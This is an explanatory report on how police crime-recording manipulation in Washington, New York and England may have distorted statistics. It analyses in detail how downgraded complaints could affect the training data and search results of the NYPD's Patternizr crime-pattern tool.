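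The investigators did not find that Smith had personally ordered anyone to misclassify a crime, according to NOTUS's *Inspection Finds 'Systemic Breakdown' in D.C Police's Crime Reporting*. She has repeatedly denied manipulating statistics. She resigned in December 2025 without having spoken to the investigators. The disciplinary cases were still under way in July 2026, so most of the findings against individuals remain allegations.

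### How the checks failed

The D.C. Office of the Inspector General published its inspection on July 28, 2026. Its staff examined records from 2015 to 2025, interviewed 30 police employees and rode along with patrols. They checked whether the department had controls that would catch a wrong classification, and concluded that those controls had suffered a "prolonged, systemic breakdown".

Until about 2013 the department had a Staff Review Unit, whose examiners compared each offence code with the officer's narrative. They worked outside the patrol chain of command, could send reports back for correction and made the final decision when officers and sergeants disagreed. The department closed the unit while it was changing computer systems and never replaced it. District commanders and their supervisors, who were accountable for the numbers, then became responsible for checking the reports. Two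 standing orders continued to assign work to the unit for more than a decade after it closed.

The records system, Mark43, made the problem worse. Authorised users could change a report, including the offence, after a supervisor had approved it. The system did not require a second approval or notify the reporting officer or that officer's supervisor. Several employees told the inspectors that people had changed classifications without the reporting officer's knowledge. Staff had a legitimate use for the editing power, which was to correct data for the FBI, but the department had no document setting out who should have it.

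Mark43 logged who had opened and edited each report, but no unit routinely reviewed the log. The department's risk management staff had never examined the accuracy of crime reporting, even after outside investigations had begun.

The inspectors also sampled 107 reports that supervisors had rejected between 2021 and 2025. Supervisors had sent back 66 of them because the narrative was blank or thin, or other required information was missing. The software had let officers submit them anyway. In 13 cases the supervisor gave no reason for the rejection. Much of this looks like carelessness, but deliberate errors are harder to detect in a system that lets through so many careless ones.

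In August 2025, a police supervisor told a dispatcher to log three calls under a single complaint number, believing that they concerned one event. The calls were about three separate burglaries close together, and the police recorded all three only because the dispatcher questioned the instruction. The inspectors treated this as an honest mistake, but it would have lowered the burglary count as much as a deliberate one.

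The inspection did not test whether the department's past figures were accurate, and the inspectors said they had not intended it to. Fields (2026), in *Washington crime stats system experienced a 'systemic breakdown' of internal controls*, correctly reported that the inspector general had not indicated any fraud or intent. This doesn't clear anyone, because the inspectors were examining the system and left individual cases to other investigations. They also recorded interviewees' accounts of supervisors who influenced classifications to match "anticipated or desired crime trends".

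The department accepted all five of the inspectors' recommendations, including one for a new review unit. But it declined to let that unit compare emergency calls with the resulting crime reports, arguing that operators don't classify calls under the criminal code. The inspectors asked it to reconsider because the comparison can reveal crimes that officers never wrote up.

### Violence fell, but perhaps by less than the police reported

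Few people who follow crime in Washington doubt that the city became safer after a surge in violence in 2023. Homicides fell by 32% in 2024, according to police figures. The crime analyst Jeff Asher told FactCheck.org that he had high confidence in the murder figures because their trend closely matches the Gun Violence Archive and the health department's count of firearm injuries. Even the commander who had described pressure to use unreported offences told the House committee that crime was nowhere near its 2023 level.

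Asher was less confident about the other figures. He believed the department's public website was understating crime and "likely overstating a decline", but the data the department sent to the FBI did not seem to have the same problem. He doubted one commander could be responsible, because recorded robberies had fallen by similar amounts across the districts.

The figures for 2026 contain an odd divergence. Council on Criminal Justice's *Crime in Washington, DC* (2026) compared the first half of the year with the same period in 2025:

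| Offence | Washington | Average of comparison cities |
|---|---|---|
| Homicide | −41% | −18% |
| Robbery | −20% | −17% |
| Gun assault | +13% | −6% |
| Aggravated assault | +45% | −2% |

It would be strange for serious assaults to rise by almost half while killings fell by two-fifths. One explanation is that officers, now under scrutiny, had begun to record incidents as serious assaults that they would previously have downgraded. If the true number of serious assaults did not change, the rise in the recorded rate from about 60 to 87 per 100,000 residents would mean that the police had been leaving out nearly a third of them in early 2025.

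That is a guess about the cause, and the evidence is mixed. The timing roughly fits. The department introduced compulsory classification training in February 2026, and by March 24 the Metropolitan Police Department's *2026 Year-to-Date Crime Comparison* (2026) showed assaults with a dangerous weapon up by 39%. New limits on editing reports came only in April, so they can't have started the rise. Axios found the increase concentrated in mid-city neighbourhoods and east of the Anacostia River. The 7th District, where investigators alleged frequent downgrading of these assaults, is east of the river, but it also has a long history of violence. Axios concluded that it was unclear how much of the rise came from more assaults and how much from a change in classification.

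### England and Wales

Police inspectors in England and Wales estimated an overall error rate, which Washington's inquiries never did, by comparing what the public had told the police with what the police recorded. In *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014), the inspectorate estimated that forces were failing to record 19% of the crimes reported to them, or more than 800,000 a year. The figure was 33% for violent offences and 26% for sexual offences. Earlier that year, the UK Statistics Authority had withdrawn its "National Statistics" quality mark from police-recorded crime figures.

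These English rates are far higher than those New York's auditors found, but the two measure different things. The English rates cover crimes that went unrecorded for any reason, which New York's audits could not easily catch. The inspectors blamed poor supervision and weak knowledge of the rules as well as pressure from performance targets.

Recording has improved since then. In a 2024 review, the Office for Statistics Regulation cited the inspectorate's estimate that forces were recording about 92% of reported crime, up from about 80% in 2014. As forces recorded more, the police count of violent crime rose steeply, while the national survey of victims showed no matching rise. The count therefore became more accurate but gave a misleading picture of the trend. The same may be happening with Washington's assault figures.

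### Does pressure cause the errors?

Washington provides some direct evidence that pressure on the numbers causes manipulation. Donigian admitted to misconduct when he named pressure as his reason, although blaming his superiors may also have helped his defence. Different commanders' accounts of the briefings support him. As in the New York surveys, witnesses remembered altered reports from before the pressure increased, so pressure can't be the only cause.

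The comparison over time is weak because nobody has counted misclassified reports for the years before Smith became chief. The review unit had also been closed for about ten years by the time he arrived, so any rise in downgrading could reflect stronger pressure, weaker controls or both. Human Rights Watch published its findings on sexual assault at about the time the unit closed, so the unit had not prevented those failures. Officers may also leave a sexual assault out of the records because they disbelieve the victim, rather than to meet crime targets.

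Differences between districts suggest that local choices mattered. All seven commanders answered to the same chief and attended the same briefings, yet investigators found thefts downgraded mainly in some districts and burglaries and assaults in others. The effects of pressure from the top seem to have depended on who ran each district and which offences were common there.

A stronger test would use many departments. The political scientist Laurel Eckhouse attempted this in *Metrics Management and Bureaucratic Accountability* (2022), which draws on American police departments that adopted CompStat at different times. Her method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in departments that adopted the system with the change over the same period in departments that had not. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all the departments equally, such as a national fall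 in crime. The method assumes that without CompStat both groups would have changed by the same amount. That assumption could fail if departments adopted CompStat because crime was already rising or because they had just hired a reforming chief.

Eckhouse linked CompStat to more arrests for minor offences, without a matching fall in serious crime. This is evidence that judging police by numbers changes what they do. But an extra arrest for a minor offence is still a real arrest, so the result doesn't show that officers falsified anything.

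When applied to police figures, the same method can't distinguish downgrading from a real fall in crime. Suppose recorded burglaries fall from 1,000 to 850 in departments that adopt CompStat, and from 1,000 to 950 in those that don't. The method attributes a fall of 100 to CompStat, but the police figures would be the same whether CompStat prevented 100 burglaries or led officers to record 100 burglaries as trespass. A finding of no effect is just as ambiguous, since better record-keeping could add as many crimes to the count as downgrading removes.

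Researchers can learn more by looking at which offences change. Downgrading should reduce recorded burglaries and thefts but not homicides, and should increase records of the lesser offences that burglaries and thefts are reclassified as. But extra patrols might also prevent burglaries without preventing murders. A convincing study would need an independent measure of crime, such as a victim survey, for each department before and after it adopted CompStat. National surveys rarely question enough people in one city to provide that.

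Ordinary error is also a serious alternative to pressure as an explanation. Asher said there were "tons of examples" of leaders pressing officers to lower crime counts, but that this was relatively rare and underreporting more often had a benign cause. According to the Washington Free Beacon, Los Angeles police admitted recording about 14,000 assaults as minor offences between 2005 and 2012. That total alone doesn't show how many of the officers were trying to improve the figures.

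## How did Patternizr learn from police records?

Patternizr learned from pairs of complaints, each labelled to show whether police had linked the two crimes to the same offender. The model learned which similarities between complaints went with a link. The links date from 2006 to 2015, a period in which some New York officers were altering reports. The NYPD has used Patternizr since December 2016, and the city's last three annual reports on the tool mention no retraining.

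Chohlas-Wood and Levine (2019) described how they built and tested Patternizr in *A Recommendation Engine to Aid in Identifying Crime Patterns*. Alex Chohlas-Wood had been the department's director of analytics, and Evan Levine was its assistant commissioner of data analytics. The test results below come from these developers.

### From one complaint to a ranked list

A pattern is a group of crimes that investigators attribute to the same offender or offenders. Evidence from each crime in a pattern can help to solve the others. Before Patternizr, an officer would read a new complaint and try to remember similar ones. Officers mostly read recent complaints from their own precincts, so they could easily miss a thief who worked across the city or returned after several months. This work took the department hundreds of thousands of hours a year.

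An analyst opens a complaint, called the seed, and runs Patternizr on it. The system retrieves a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each past complaint of the same type and lists the complaints from the highest score down, ten at a time. The analyst compares the most likely matches with the seed and decides whether any belong in the same pattern. Filters for distance, time, type of premises and keywords can remove complaints from the list but don't change its order. A specialist unit must approve a pattern before it becomes official.

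Patternizr has separate models for burglary, robbery and grand larceny. Each compares complaints only with others of the same type, so the grand larceny model excludes any theft that an officer recorded as petit larceny. Users asked the developers to include petit larcenies, since they differ from grand larcenies only in the value of the goods. Users also wanted to compare robberies with grand larcenies, which may differ only in whether the thief used force. Chohlas-Wood and Levine were considering both changes for a second version.

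### Links from investigators and from arrests

The developers used about 10,000 past patterns for each type of crime as labels. Investigators had identified some by hand. The developers built others from arrest records, by grouping complaints when police had arrested the same person for several crimes of the same type within two days. The patterns covered about 30,000 complaints of each type, out of the 200,000 to 400,000 the department recorded over the ten years.

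It isn't clear how many of the links came from arrests, because the published figures are hard to reconcile. Chohlas-Wood and Levine wrote that about 8 in every 100 million possible pairs of burglaries were in the same manually identified pattern. With 200,000 to 400,000 burglaries, that comes to 1,600 to 6,400 pairs. But a pattern of three complaints contains three pairs, so 10,000 patterns of that size would contain 30,000. Either one of the figures is wrong, or the smaller number leaves out the arrest groups and most of the links came from arrests.

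Both kinds of label depend on what police found out. If one man committed two burglaries and nobody connected them, the pair appeared in the training data as unrelated. The model therefore learned to recognise pairs of crimes like those the NYPD had linked, which only approximate the pairs committed by the same offender.

### Choosing the unrelated pairs

Two hundred thousand burglaries make about 20 billion possible pairs, nearly all of them unrelated. The developers kept every linked pair and sampled the rest, because the full set would not fit in the computer's memory.

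A purely random sample of unrelated pairs would have made the task too easy. A typical pair might be a burglary in the Bronx in 2007 and another on Staten Island in 2014, which a model could separate from real patterns by distance and date alone. Such a model would be little help with the harder job of deciding which of one neighbourhood's burglaries in one month belong together.

For each crime in a pattern, the developers therefore included 2% of the unrelated crimes within 3,500 feet, about two-thirds of a mile, and 0.1% of those within 80 days. They adjusted these limits until the models gave the other features roughly as much importance as distance and time. They also added a much larger number of distant pairs. Finally, they removed some pairs at random, which left 20 to 32 million for training each model. Linked pairs made up 0.2% of the burglary set, 0.08% of the robbery set and 0.06%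 of the grand larceny set.

This was a sensible solution, but it probably also led the developers to include more pairs with the wrong label. Investigators are most likely to have missed a real link between crimes that are close together in place or time, and the developers chose more of those pairs.

### What the models compare

The models don't read complaints directly. For each pair, a program first calculates up to 39 numbers, most of which measure how alike the two complaints are in some respect. These are the features, and they fall into five kinds:

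| Kind of feature | Examples | Does it depend on how the officer wrote the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Distance apart; how common crime is at each place | Slightly |
| Date and time | Days apart; time of day; time of week | Slightly |
| Categories | Offence classification; type of premises; weapon; whether the crime was attempted or completed | Heavily, since the officer chooses the category |
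| Suspects | Height; weight; number of suspects; force used | Partly, since the details come from victims and witnesses |
| Free text | Narrative; property taken; victim's actions; method of flight | Almost entirely |

Downgrading a crime can change three of these: the offence classification, the property taken and the narrative.

The developers used the department's own offence categories, three of which cover residential burglary. Since the same burglar might commit all three kinds, the developers asked experienced officers to combine the categories into broader groups, and used those as well.

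For categories, a match on a rare value counts for more than a match on a common one. The score is 1 minus the chance that two randomly chosen complaints would match on a value at least as rare. Suppose burglars entered through a door in 900 of 1,000 burglaries, through a window in 90 and through the roof in 10. Two roof burglaries score 0.9999, two window burglaries 0.99 and two door burglaries 0.18. Two burglaries with different methods of entry score zero, so changing a single category can remove a strong match.

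The text features also give more weight to rare words. For robberies and grand larcenies, the program turns each piece of text into a list of weighted words. A word's weight rises with the number of times it appears in that complaint and falls with the number of other complaints that contain it. The program then measures how closely two complaints' lists agree, using cosine similarity. Two narratives that both mention a hypodermic needle will usually agree more than two that both mention a door. The burglary model scores matching words in much the same way as it scores matching categories. All three models also count words that appear in both complaints but nowhere in the training data.

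Patternizr compares descriptions of stolen property as text and has no feature for the property's value, so two thefts of watches resemble each other whatever the watches cost.

The developers left out of the models' inputs whether two crimes happened in the same precinct, because they wanted to find patterns that crossed precinct boundaries. They also excluded the suspect's race and gender, and gave the general area of each pair of crimes only in squares more than nine miles wide, so that a model could not use a neighbourhood as a stand-in for race.

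### How a random forest produces a score

Each model is a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts pairs of complaints using a series of yes-or-no tests on their features. The first test might be whether two crimes happened within half a mile of each other and, if they did, the next might be whether the narratives share unusual words. Each pair ends up in a final group, and its score from that tree is based on how many of the training pairs in that group were linked.

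During training, an automatic procedure chooses each question so that the resulting groups mix linked and unlinked pairs as little as possible. It measures how mixed a group is with the Gini index, which for two classes is 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of linked pairs. The index is 0 when all the pairs are of one kind and 0.5 when the group is evenly split.

One tree can easily memorise its training data, so the developers used up to 220 trees for each crime type. Each tree trained on a different random sample of pairs and could consider only a random selection of features at each question. The forest combines the trees' results into one score.

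Decision trees suit this problem because the result of one test can determine which test comes next. Pickpockets may work a single street corner while shoplifters travel across the city, so distance should count for more with pickpocketing than with shoplifting. A tree can learn that difference without anyone writing a rule for it.

The developers discarded most of the unlinked pairs from the training data, so linked pairs were far more common there than among all possible pairs. A score of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean an 80% chance that two crimes share an offender, even though the city's reports describe the output as a "probability". This matters less than it might, since analysts work from the order of the list.

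### How well it rebuilt old patterns

For each type of crime, the developers chose 150 official patterns that they had kept out of the training data. They used one complaint from each pattern as the seed and checked where the model ranked the others. A pattern counted as completely rebuilt if all its other complaints ranked above every complaint from outside it. The second, easier measure required only one of the pattern's other complaints to appear in the top ten. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

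| Crime type | Completely rebuilt | At least one match in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 37% (29–45%) | 82% (76–88%) |
| Robbery | 26% (19–33%) | 78% (71–84%) |
| Grand larceny | 27% (20–34%) | 76% (69–83%) |

These are good results for such a large search. Ten complaints picked at random from 200,000 would include a particular one about once in 20,000 attempts.

The test measures agreement with past investigators. Chohlas-Wood and Levine argued that it probably understates performance, because the model gets no credit for finding a real link that investigators missed. But the test may also be easier than the actual job, since it includes only patterns that people had already found, often because the crimes were close together or obviously alike. It can't show how well Patternizr finds patterns that people overlook, which is the main reason for having it. It also can't reveal when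 an official pattern was wrong.

The developers also found that the narrative, the distance between crimes and the number of days between them were among the most important features in all three models. Experienced investigators agreed that these were the right things to look at. The wording of a report therefore substantially affects the result.

### The comparison with existing practice

The developers tested whether Patternizr would save time by comparing it with a simple imitation of the old method, which searched only complaints from the seed's own precinct, starting with those closest in time to the seed. Patternizr usually ranked the matching complaint higher for all three types of crime.

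The comparison used only patterns within one precinct, because the imitation of an investigator could not have found the others. Chohlas-Wood and Levine called the result conservative for that reason. But a real investigator also remembers unusual details and can search by keyword, which the imitation did not do. The test shows that Patternizr is better than reading complaints in date order. To show that it is better than an experienced officer, the developers would have needed to give both the same cases.

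### The test for racial disparity

The developers then drew 5 to 10 million random pairs for each crime type and selected those that scored above 0.5. They compared how often suspects of each race appeared in these high-scoring pairs and in random pairs. Each race's share of the high-scoring pairs was either lower than its share of the random pairs or statistically indistinguishable from it.

This is reasonable evidence that the models don't single out complaints about suspects of a particular race. But the random pairs come from the same database, so if the police recorded suspects of one race too often, both sides of the comparison would contain the same excess. The test also doesn't measure whether the models' mistakes fall more heavily on one group. It covers pairs that score above 0.5, whereas an analyst sees the ten highest-ranked complaints whatever their scores. Many grand larcenies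 have no description of a suspect, so the results for that model are less certain.

The models could still use race even though it was left out as a feature. The text features compare all the words in a narrative, which may include a description of the suspect, and Chohlas-Wood and Levine don't mention removing such descriptions.

### In use since 2016

The NYPD introduced Patternizr in December 2016, after about two years of development. It runs inside the Domain Awareness System, the department's citywide network of databases, cameras and other sensors. Calculating the scores for past complaints took 19.4 days on about 1,600 processor cores. The system covered ten years of burglaries and robberies but only three years of grand larcenies. Three times a day, it scores new complaints and rescores any that officers have revised, so a later change to a report also changes its matches.

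During 2017 the department hired about 100 civilian crime analysts and trained them to use Patternizr daily. Between January and July 2018, staff ran about 400 complaints a week through it, roughly 30% of the burglaries, robberies and grand larcenies recorded in that time. The civilian analysts accounted for about 80% of this use.

Analysts also created more than 90 preliminary patterns a week with the tool. Chohlas-Wood and Levine took this as a sign of its value, but they didn't report how many of these patterns the specialist units approved, how many led to an arrest or how many the analysts would have found anyway.

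Their best example is a single case in which a man stealing a drill from a Home Depot near Yankee Stadium attacked an employee with a hypodermic needle. Patternizr returned a similar robbery at another branch seven miles south in Manhattan. The Columbian reported that Rebecca Shutt, the Bronx analyst on the case, said she would not otherwise have known about complaints from other precincts. Police linked the man to two more thefts, and he pleaded guilty to larceny and assault. The match probably depended on officers having recorded details such as "drill" and "needle" in both reports. The public learned of Patternizr only in March 2019, more than two years after it was introduced.

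### Is Patternizr still in use?

The NYPD was still using Patternizr in 2025. At a City Council hearing that February, Deputy Commissioner Michael Gerber named it as one of three department tools that use AI, along with facial recognition and the gunshot detector ShotSpotter (transcript in citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's use of AI technologies in Patternizer, ShotSpotter, and facial recognition*, 2025). A council member pointed out that the department had testified in December 2023 that it used no AI.

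Gerber also said that none of the three was predictive, because they look at "historical data", according to citymeetings.nyc's *NYPD's use of artificial intelligence and predictive policing* (2025). Whether Patternizr is predictive depends on the definition. It doesn't forecast where crime will happen, but Chohlas-Wood and Levine used a broader definition of predictive policing that includes solving past crimes through statistical predictions.

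The most recent official record, NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), covers 2025 and lists Patternizr among the department's tools. Its only update for that year is "routine maintenance". The entry still describes three separate models trained on patterns from 2006 to 2015, so there is no sign of the second version that would have included petit larcenies. The previous report, by New York City (2025), also listed only routine maintenance, and the one before it, by New York City (2024), listed no update.

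These entries are good but incomplete evidence that the department never retrained the models. Much of the wording is the same from year to year, so staff may have copied an old description without checking it. However, the report was an obvious place to disclose retraining, and the city's children's services agency did so in the 2025 report, saying it had retrained one of its models on newer cases.

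NYPD's *Data Analysis Tools* (2026), a policy dated February 4, doesn't show whether the department still uses Patternizr. It names products from Domino Data Labs and IBM Cognos, but not Patternizr. The department withheld the names of other products on the grounds that revealing them would interfere with investigations and that they aren't already public. The second reason could hardly apply to Patternizr, which its developers had described in a journal seven years earlier. After public comments about the lack of standard definitions, the department also removed a statement in the draft that its data analysis tools do not use AI or machine learning.

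Chohlas-Wood (2026), who has left the department, wrote in *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York* that the department's official position as of March 2025 was that it had permanently adopted no new AI system since Patternizr. He also noted that the city's list leaves out some tools that most people would call AI, including licence plate readers and a trial of software that reviews body-camera footage. Other NYPD models may therefore have learned from crime reports without appearing on the list.

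## Did the manipulation reach Patternizr, and what could it have done?

The manipulation reached Patternizr in at least one way. Officers had downgraded some crimes or never written them up, so those crimes were missing from its training data. How much this changed its results is unknown, though a rough calculation suggests that the model itself was little affected. Analysts are probably affected more, because they can't use the tool to find a theft that officers filed under the wrong offence.

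### Complaints, not CompStat totals

Chohlas-Wood and Levine trained Patternizr on individual complaints and on the links that investigators and arrests had established between them, not on CompStat's weekly totals. But the department counts those totals from the same complaints, so an officer who valued an $1,100 theft at $900 to improve the precinct's figures also removed it from the grand larcenies that Patternizr could learn from.

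The dates also overlap. The training patterns run from 2006 to 2015, a period that includes Schoolcraft's recordings, the audits of 2009 and 2010, and the department's disciplining of 19 Bronx officers for underreporting.

Patternizr has no model for assaults, so the relevant audit estimate is the shortfall of over 2,000 grand larcenies in 2009. If every year had been like 2009, about 20,000 grand larcenies would be missing over ten years, compared with at most 400,000 in the collection. That is roughly 5%, or more if the collection was smaller. This estimate has the same limits as the audits.

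Patternizr's training data and the complaints an analyst can search come from different years. The department doesn't appear to have retrained the models, so they reflect how officers wrote reports up to 2015. A search covers the complaints in the system now, including new ones. When Patternizr launched, it held only three years of grand larcenies, so an analyst could not have found one from 2009 even if officers had recorded it correctly. If the Queens transit complaints that led to a captain's removal in 2025 were recent, they came too late to affect training but could have been missing from searches.

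### Crimes that officers never recorded

The sociologist Moskos (2010) gives the example of a tourist who reports a robbery just before flying home to Germany. The police, knowing she is leaving, record it as lost property. He adds that she may have invented the robbery to claim on her insurance, so the officers' choice isn't necessarily dishonest.

If the robbery was real, the model had one fewer example but didn't learn anything false from its absence. The effect would be larger if officers regularly failed to record one kind of robbery, such as those where the victim would not return to the station to see detectives. The model would then have had few examples of how the people who commit such robberies behave.

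If a robbery has no complaint on record, an analyst can't start a Patternizr search from it or find it through one, and no improvement to the model can change that. Patternizr doesn't search records of 911 calls.

Moskos also observes that people who use crime data generally accept consistent errors. But consistency doesn't help an analyst looking for the record of one particular robbery.

### Thefts recorded as petit larceny

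Moskos points out that a $2,000 laptop may sell for less than $1,000 on eBay, which is enough to justify recording its theft as a misdemeanour. The complaint still exists, often with an accurate narrative, but Patternizr's grand larceny model does not use it.

In one of the developers' own cases, an analyst was looking at the theft of a watch from a locker in a Midtown hotel gym. Patternizr returned three other complaints in which someone had taken watches and jewellery from gym lockers in the same area, in the late afternoon or early evening. Investigators then identified two suspects from video footage. If an officer had valued one of those watches at $900, that theft would not have appeared in the results, even if it had the clearest footage. If the analyst had started from the undervalued theft, Patternizr would have had no scores to retrieve.

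Adding petit larcenies to Patternizr, as the analysts had asked, would bring many downgraded thefts back into its data, whatever the officer's motive for downgrading them. In 2019 a police spokesperson said the department was working on adding them, according to TechTarget's *NYPD's Patternizr crime analysis tool raises AI bias concerns*, but there is still no sign of the change.

The existing model could probably score petit larcenies without retraining, because it has no feature for value, though their different offence classification would lower their scores somewhat. Computing time may be a bigger obstacle. In Smith and Purtell's data, grand larcenies made up about 35% of all larcenies, so adding petit larcenies would nearly triple the number of complaints and multiply the possible pairs by about eight. Analysts would also have more false matches to read through.

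### Reports edited to fit another offence

Some edits change a recorded value and also remove the complaint from a model's data. One retired officer described recording a robbery as a misdemeanour larceny and a misdemeanour assault. If officers had done this with one of the two Home Depot needle robberies, the robbery model could not have matched them, because it would have had only one of the two complaints.

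A smaller edit could have weakened the match. Chohlas-Wood and Levine thought the model had linked the robberies because of their time of day, the weapon, words such as "drill" and "needle", and a category for robberies that begin as shoplifting. An officer who left out the needle would have removed two of those similarities, the weapon and the word "needle".

Honest mistakes can have the same effect. Griffard (2019), in *A Bias-Free Predictive Policing Tool?*, imagines an officer who types "drinl" for "drill", and another who writes "needle" when a shoplifter was holding a knitting needle. The first mistake could hide a real match and the second could suggest a false one.

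During training, edited narratives would have made some linked crimes look less alike than they were, so the model would have learned to rely a little less on wording. This effect is probably small, because the edits that help a commander most tend to remove the complaint from Patternizr. A burglary recorded as trespass is no longer in the burglary collection, so its narrative can't affect the training of the burglary model.

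Later corrections help Patternizr's search but do not change its model. If auditors restore a theft to grand larceny, Patternizr can score the revised complaint within a day.

### Links that investigators missed

Downgrading can also cause a wrong label. Suppose a thief commits four thefts and investigators link the first two. The third involves a similar method to those two and happens near the fourth, so it would have connected them all, but the precinct downgraded it to petit larceny. The fourth theft then stays outside the pattern and is labelled in the developers' data as unrelated to the first two.

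The way the developers chose their training pairs limited this damage. Every unrelated pair included at least one crime from a known pattern, so training never paired two thefts that were both outside known patterns. The developers also sampled only about 2% of the nearby crimes they treated as unrelated. Even if investigators had missed 15,000 real links between these nearby thefts, only about 300 would have entered the training data mislabelled. The published totals imply that the grand larceny model had between 12,000 and 19,000 correctly labelled links, so those 300 would have lowered the scores of similar pairs only slightly.

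Most missed links probably had nothing to do with manipulation, since investigators mostly read recent complaints from their own precincts. Both complaints are in the system, so an analyst can still find the link today, although it may be further down the list.

### How much would the model lose?

Suppose a thief commits a series of four grand larcenies, and each theft has a 10% chance of being downgraded by precinct staff, independently of the others. A pair of thefts is still available to Patternizr only if staff downgraded neither, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. The probability that all four thefts remain available is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

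| Share of thefts downgraded | Pairs that survive | Series with all four thefts | Series with at least two thefts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 81% | Over 99.9% |
| 10% | 81% | 66% | 99.6% |
| 20% | 64% | 41% | 97.3% |

The 5% row is closest to the rough estimate for grand larceny. At 10%, a third of the series would be missing a theft, but nearly all would still contain at least one pair for the model to learn from.

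Random losses like these would hardly change what the model learned. The surviving pairs would be a fair sample of the originals, with about the same distances, gaps in time and shared words. Unrelated pairs would also survive 81% of the time, so the ratio of linked to unrelated pairs would stay the same. Having fewer examples would make the model's estimates slightly less precise but would not bias them.

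Real downgrading is unlikely to be random. An officer can't turn a pickpocketing into petit larceny by lowering the value, because theft from a person is grand larceny whatever the goods are worth. Few supervisors would accept a value of $900 for a diamond necklace. The thefts most likely to be downgraded are of goods worth slightly more than $1,000, such as a laptop or a bag of shoplifted clothes.

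Suppose half the thefts are pickpocketings, which staff never downgrade, and half are shoplifting, of which they downgrade 20%. The overall loss is still 10%. But all the linked pickpocketing pairs remain and only 64% of the linked shoplifting pairs do, so shoplifting falls from half of the linked pairs to 39%. Since pickpockets tend to stay in one area and shoplifters travel, the training data would over-represent linked crimes that were close together, and the model might give distance too much weight.

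A decision tree can reduce this problem by learning a separate rule for shoplifting, though it would have fewer examples to learn from. It can't learn separate rules for cheap and expensive goods, because it has no feature for value. If people who steal $1,100 phones behave differently from people who steal $10,000 watches, the model would learn mostly from the watch thefts and apply what it learned to both.

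Downgrading may also be concentrated in certain precincts. If one precinct downgraded every theft in 100 of the 1,000 series and the others downgraded none, 90% of the pairs would remain, more than under random loss. But all 100 of those series would disappear, whereas random loss would remove every pair from only about four. The model would be only slightly worse, but victims in that precinct would lose most of its benefit.

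The real loss of training links could be smaller than any of these examples suggests. Once investigators have identified a pattern, detectives and a specialist unit read its complaints, which makes downgrading them riskier. Dishonest officers may therefore have concentrated on thefts that nobody had linked, though there is no evidence either way.

### *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*

The broader claim that police misconduct contaminates police software draws heavily on *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* (2019), by Richardson, Schultz and Crawford of the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University. Their definition of "dirty data" covers records produced by corrupt, biased or unlawful policing, including crime figures that police deliberately manipulated.

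*Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* identified 13 American jurisdictions where the use or development of predictive policing systems overlapped with official findings of police misconduct. In nine, data from the period of misconduct "was available to train or otherwise inform" the systems. The paper could not reach a conclusion about the other four. In MuckRock's *Predictive policing in DOJ-cited jurisdictions is bad policy, AI Now says*, co-author Rashida Richardson attributed this to a lack of transparency.

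New York appears to be one of the nine, but the case for including it is weaker than it first looks. The paper's introduction describes the CompStat allegations and the survey of retired commanders. The appendix, where Richardson and colleagues set out the evidence for each jurisdiction, instead relies on unlawful and racially biased stops, searches and arrests between 2003 and 2012. It links these to HunchLab, a crime-forecasting program that the NYPD tested in 2015 using past crime data. But an unlawful street stop doesn't by itself alter a burglary report, and HunchLab's maker said it would not use arrest data. Downgrading would have been more relevant evidence because it changes the crime reports themselves.

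The article doesn't mention Patternizr, which the public learned of only two months before it came out.

The link is much more direct in Chicago, where the Strategic Subject List scored nearly 400,000 people on their risk of being involved in a shooting, partly from their past arrests. Federal investigators found that inaccurate police reports had led to some false arrests there, and such an arrest could directly affect a person's score.

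An overlap in dates shows only that bad records could have reached a system. Richardson and colleagues recognise this about Los Angeles, where the misrecorded assaults came to light only in 2015. By then the department was already working with PredPol, another forecasting company, but the researchers found no evidence that its system had used the faulty records.

Early versions of Richardson and colleagues' argument made stronger claims. One draft said that such policing "leads to inaccuracies", whereas the published article says it raises the risk of them. The Next Web's *Predictive policing is a scam that perpetuates systemic bias* (2019) quoted an early version as saying that nine jurisdictions "appear to have used" the data. MuckRock reported without that qualification that nine had used it.

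Patternizr's developers described which complaints they used, and the department confirmed that officers had altered some complaints in those years. This is stronger evidence than an overlap in dates. It shows that the training data were incomplete, but not that the model's rankings changed.

The likely harm also differs from the one *Dirty Data* mainly warns about, which is that software will send police back to communities they already police too heavily. In a footnote, the paper concedes that hidden crimes could have the opposite effect, but it considers over-policing the far more serious civil rights problem. Downgrading thefts would most directly harm victims whose cases nobody connects. It could also harm defendants. Griffard argues that prosecutors should disclose Patternizr results when a high-scoring match points to a different offender, but a downgraded theft would never appear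 in those results.

The New Orleans police replied to the article by denying that they had used Palantir's software for predictive policing, calling it "a data visualization tool". The denial wasn't very convincing, because the department's director of analytics had acknowledged using the software to build a "risk assessment" database covering about 1% of the population.

A more serious disagreement is over whether bad police data can be repaired. Jeffrey Brantingham, who founded PredPol, argued in 2018 that researchers should find and correct biases in police data rather than reject the data outright. Richardson and colleagues doubted this would work, because police departments have little incentive to identify their own bad records and there is no technical fix for information that nobody recorded. They are right about unrecorded crimes, but a grand larceny filed as petit larceny is still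 in the department's database, and a wider search could find it.

### Who has made the charge against Patternizr?

Griffard, a lawyer at New York's Legal Aid Society, wrote the most detailed critique of Patternizr. She mainly argues that biased policing and reporting have made Black and Latino people overrepresented among recorded suspects, so a tool that searches those records will keep turning up Black and Latino suspects. She also worries that analysts will trust a computer's suggestion too readily and then look only for evidence that supports it. She discusses data-entry errors but not the deliberate downgrading of crimes.

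Her article does give another example of how people outside the police can affect which data the models receive. Some New York shops gave minor shoplifters a notice banning them from the premises. If they returned and stole again, prosecutors could charge them with burglary, a felony, even if the goods were cheap. A shop's policy could therefore affect whether a small theft was classed as burglary, which Patternizr covers, or petit larceny, which it doesn't cover.

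Darin Stewart, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told TechTarget that removing race and gender from the inputs was the bare minimum, because the model still learned from "historical outcomes" that might reflect past bias. The police replied that their fairness test had found no sign of bias. Neither he nor the police mentioned altered complaints, which the test was not designed to detect.

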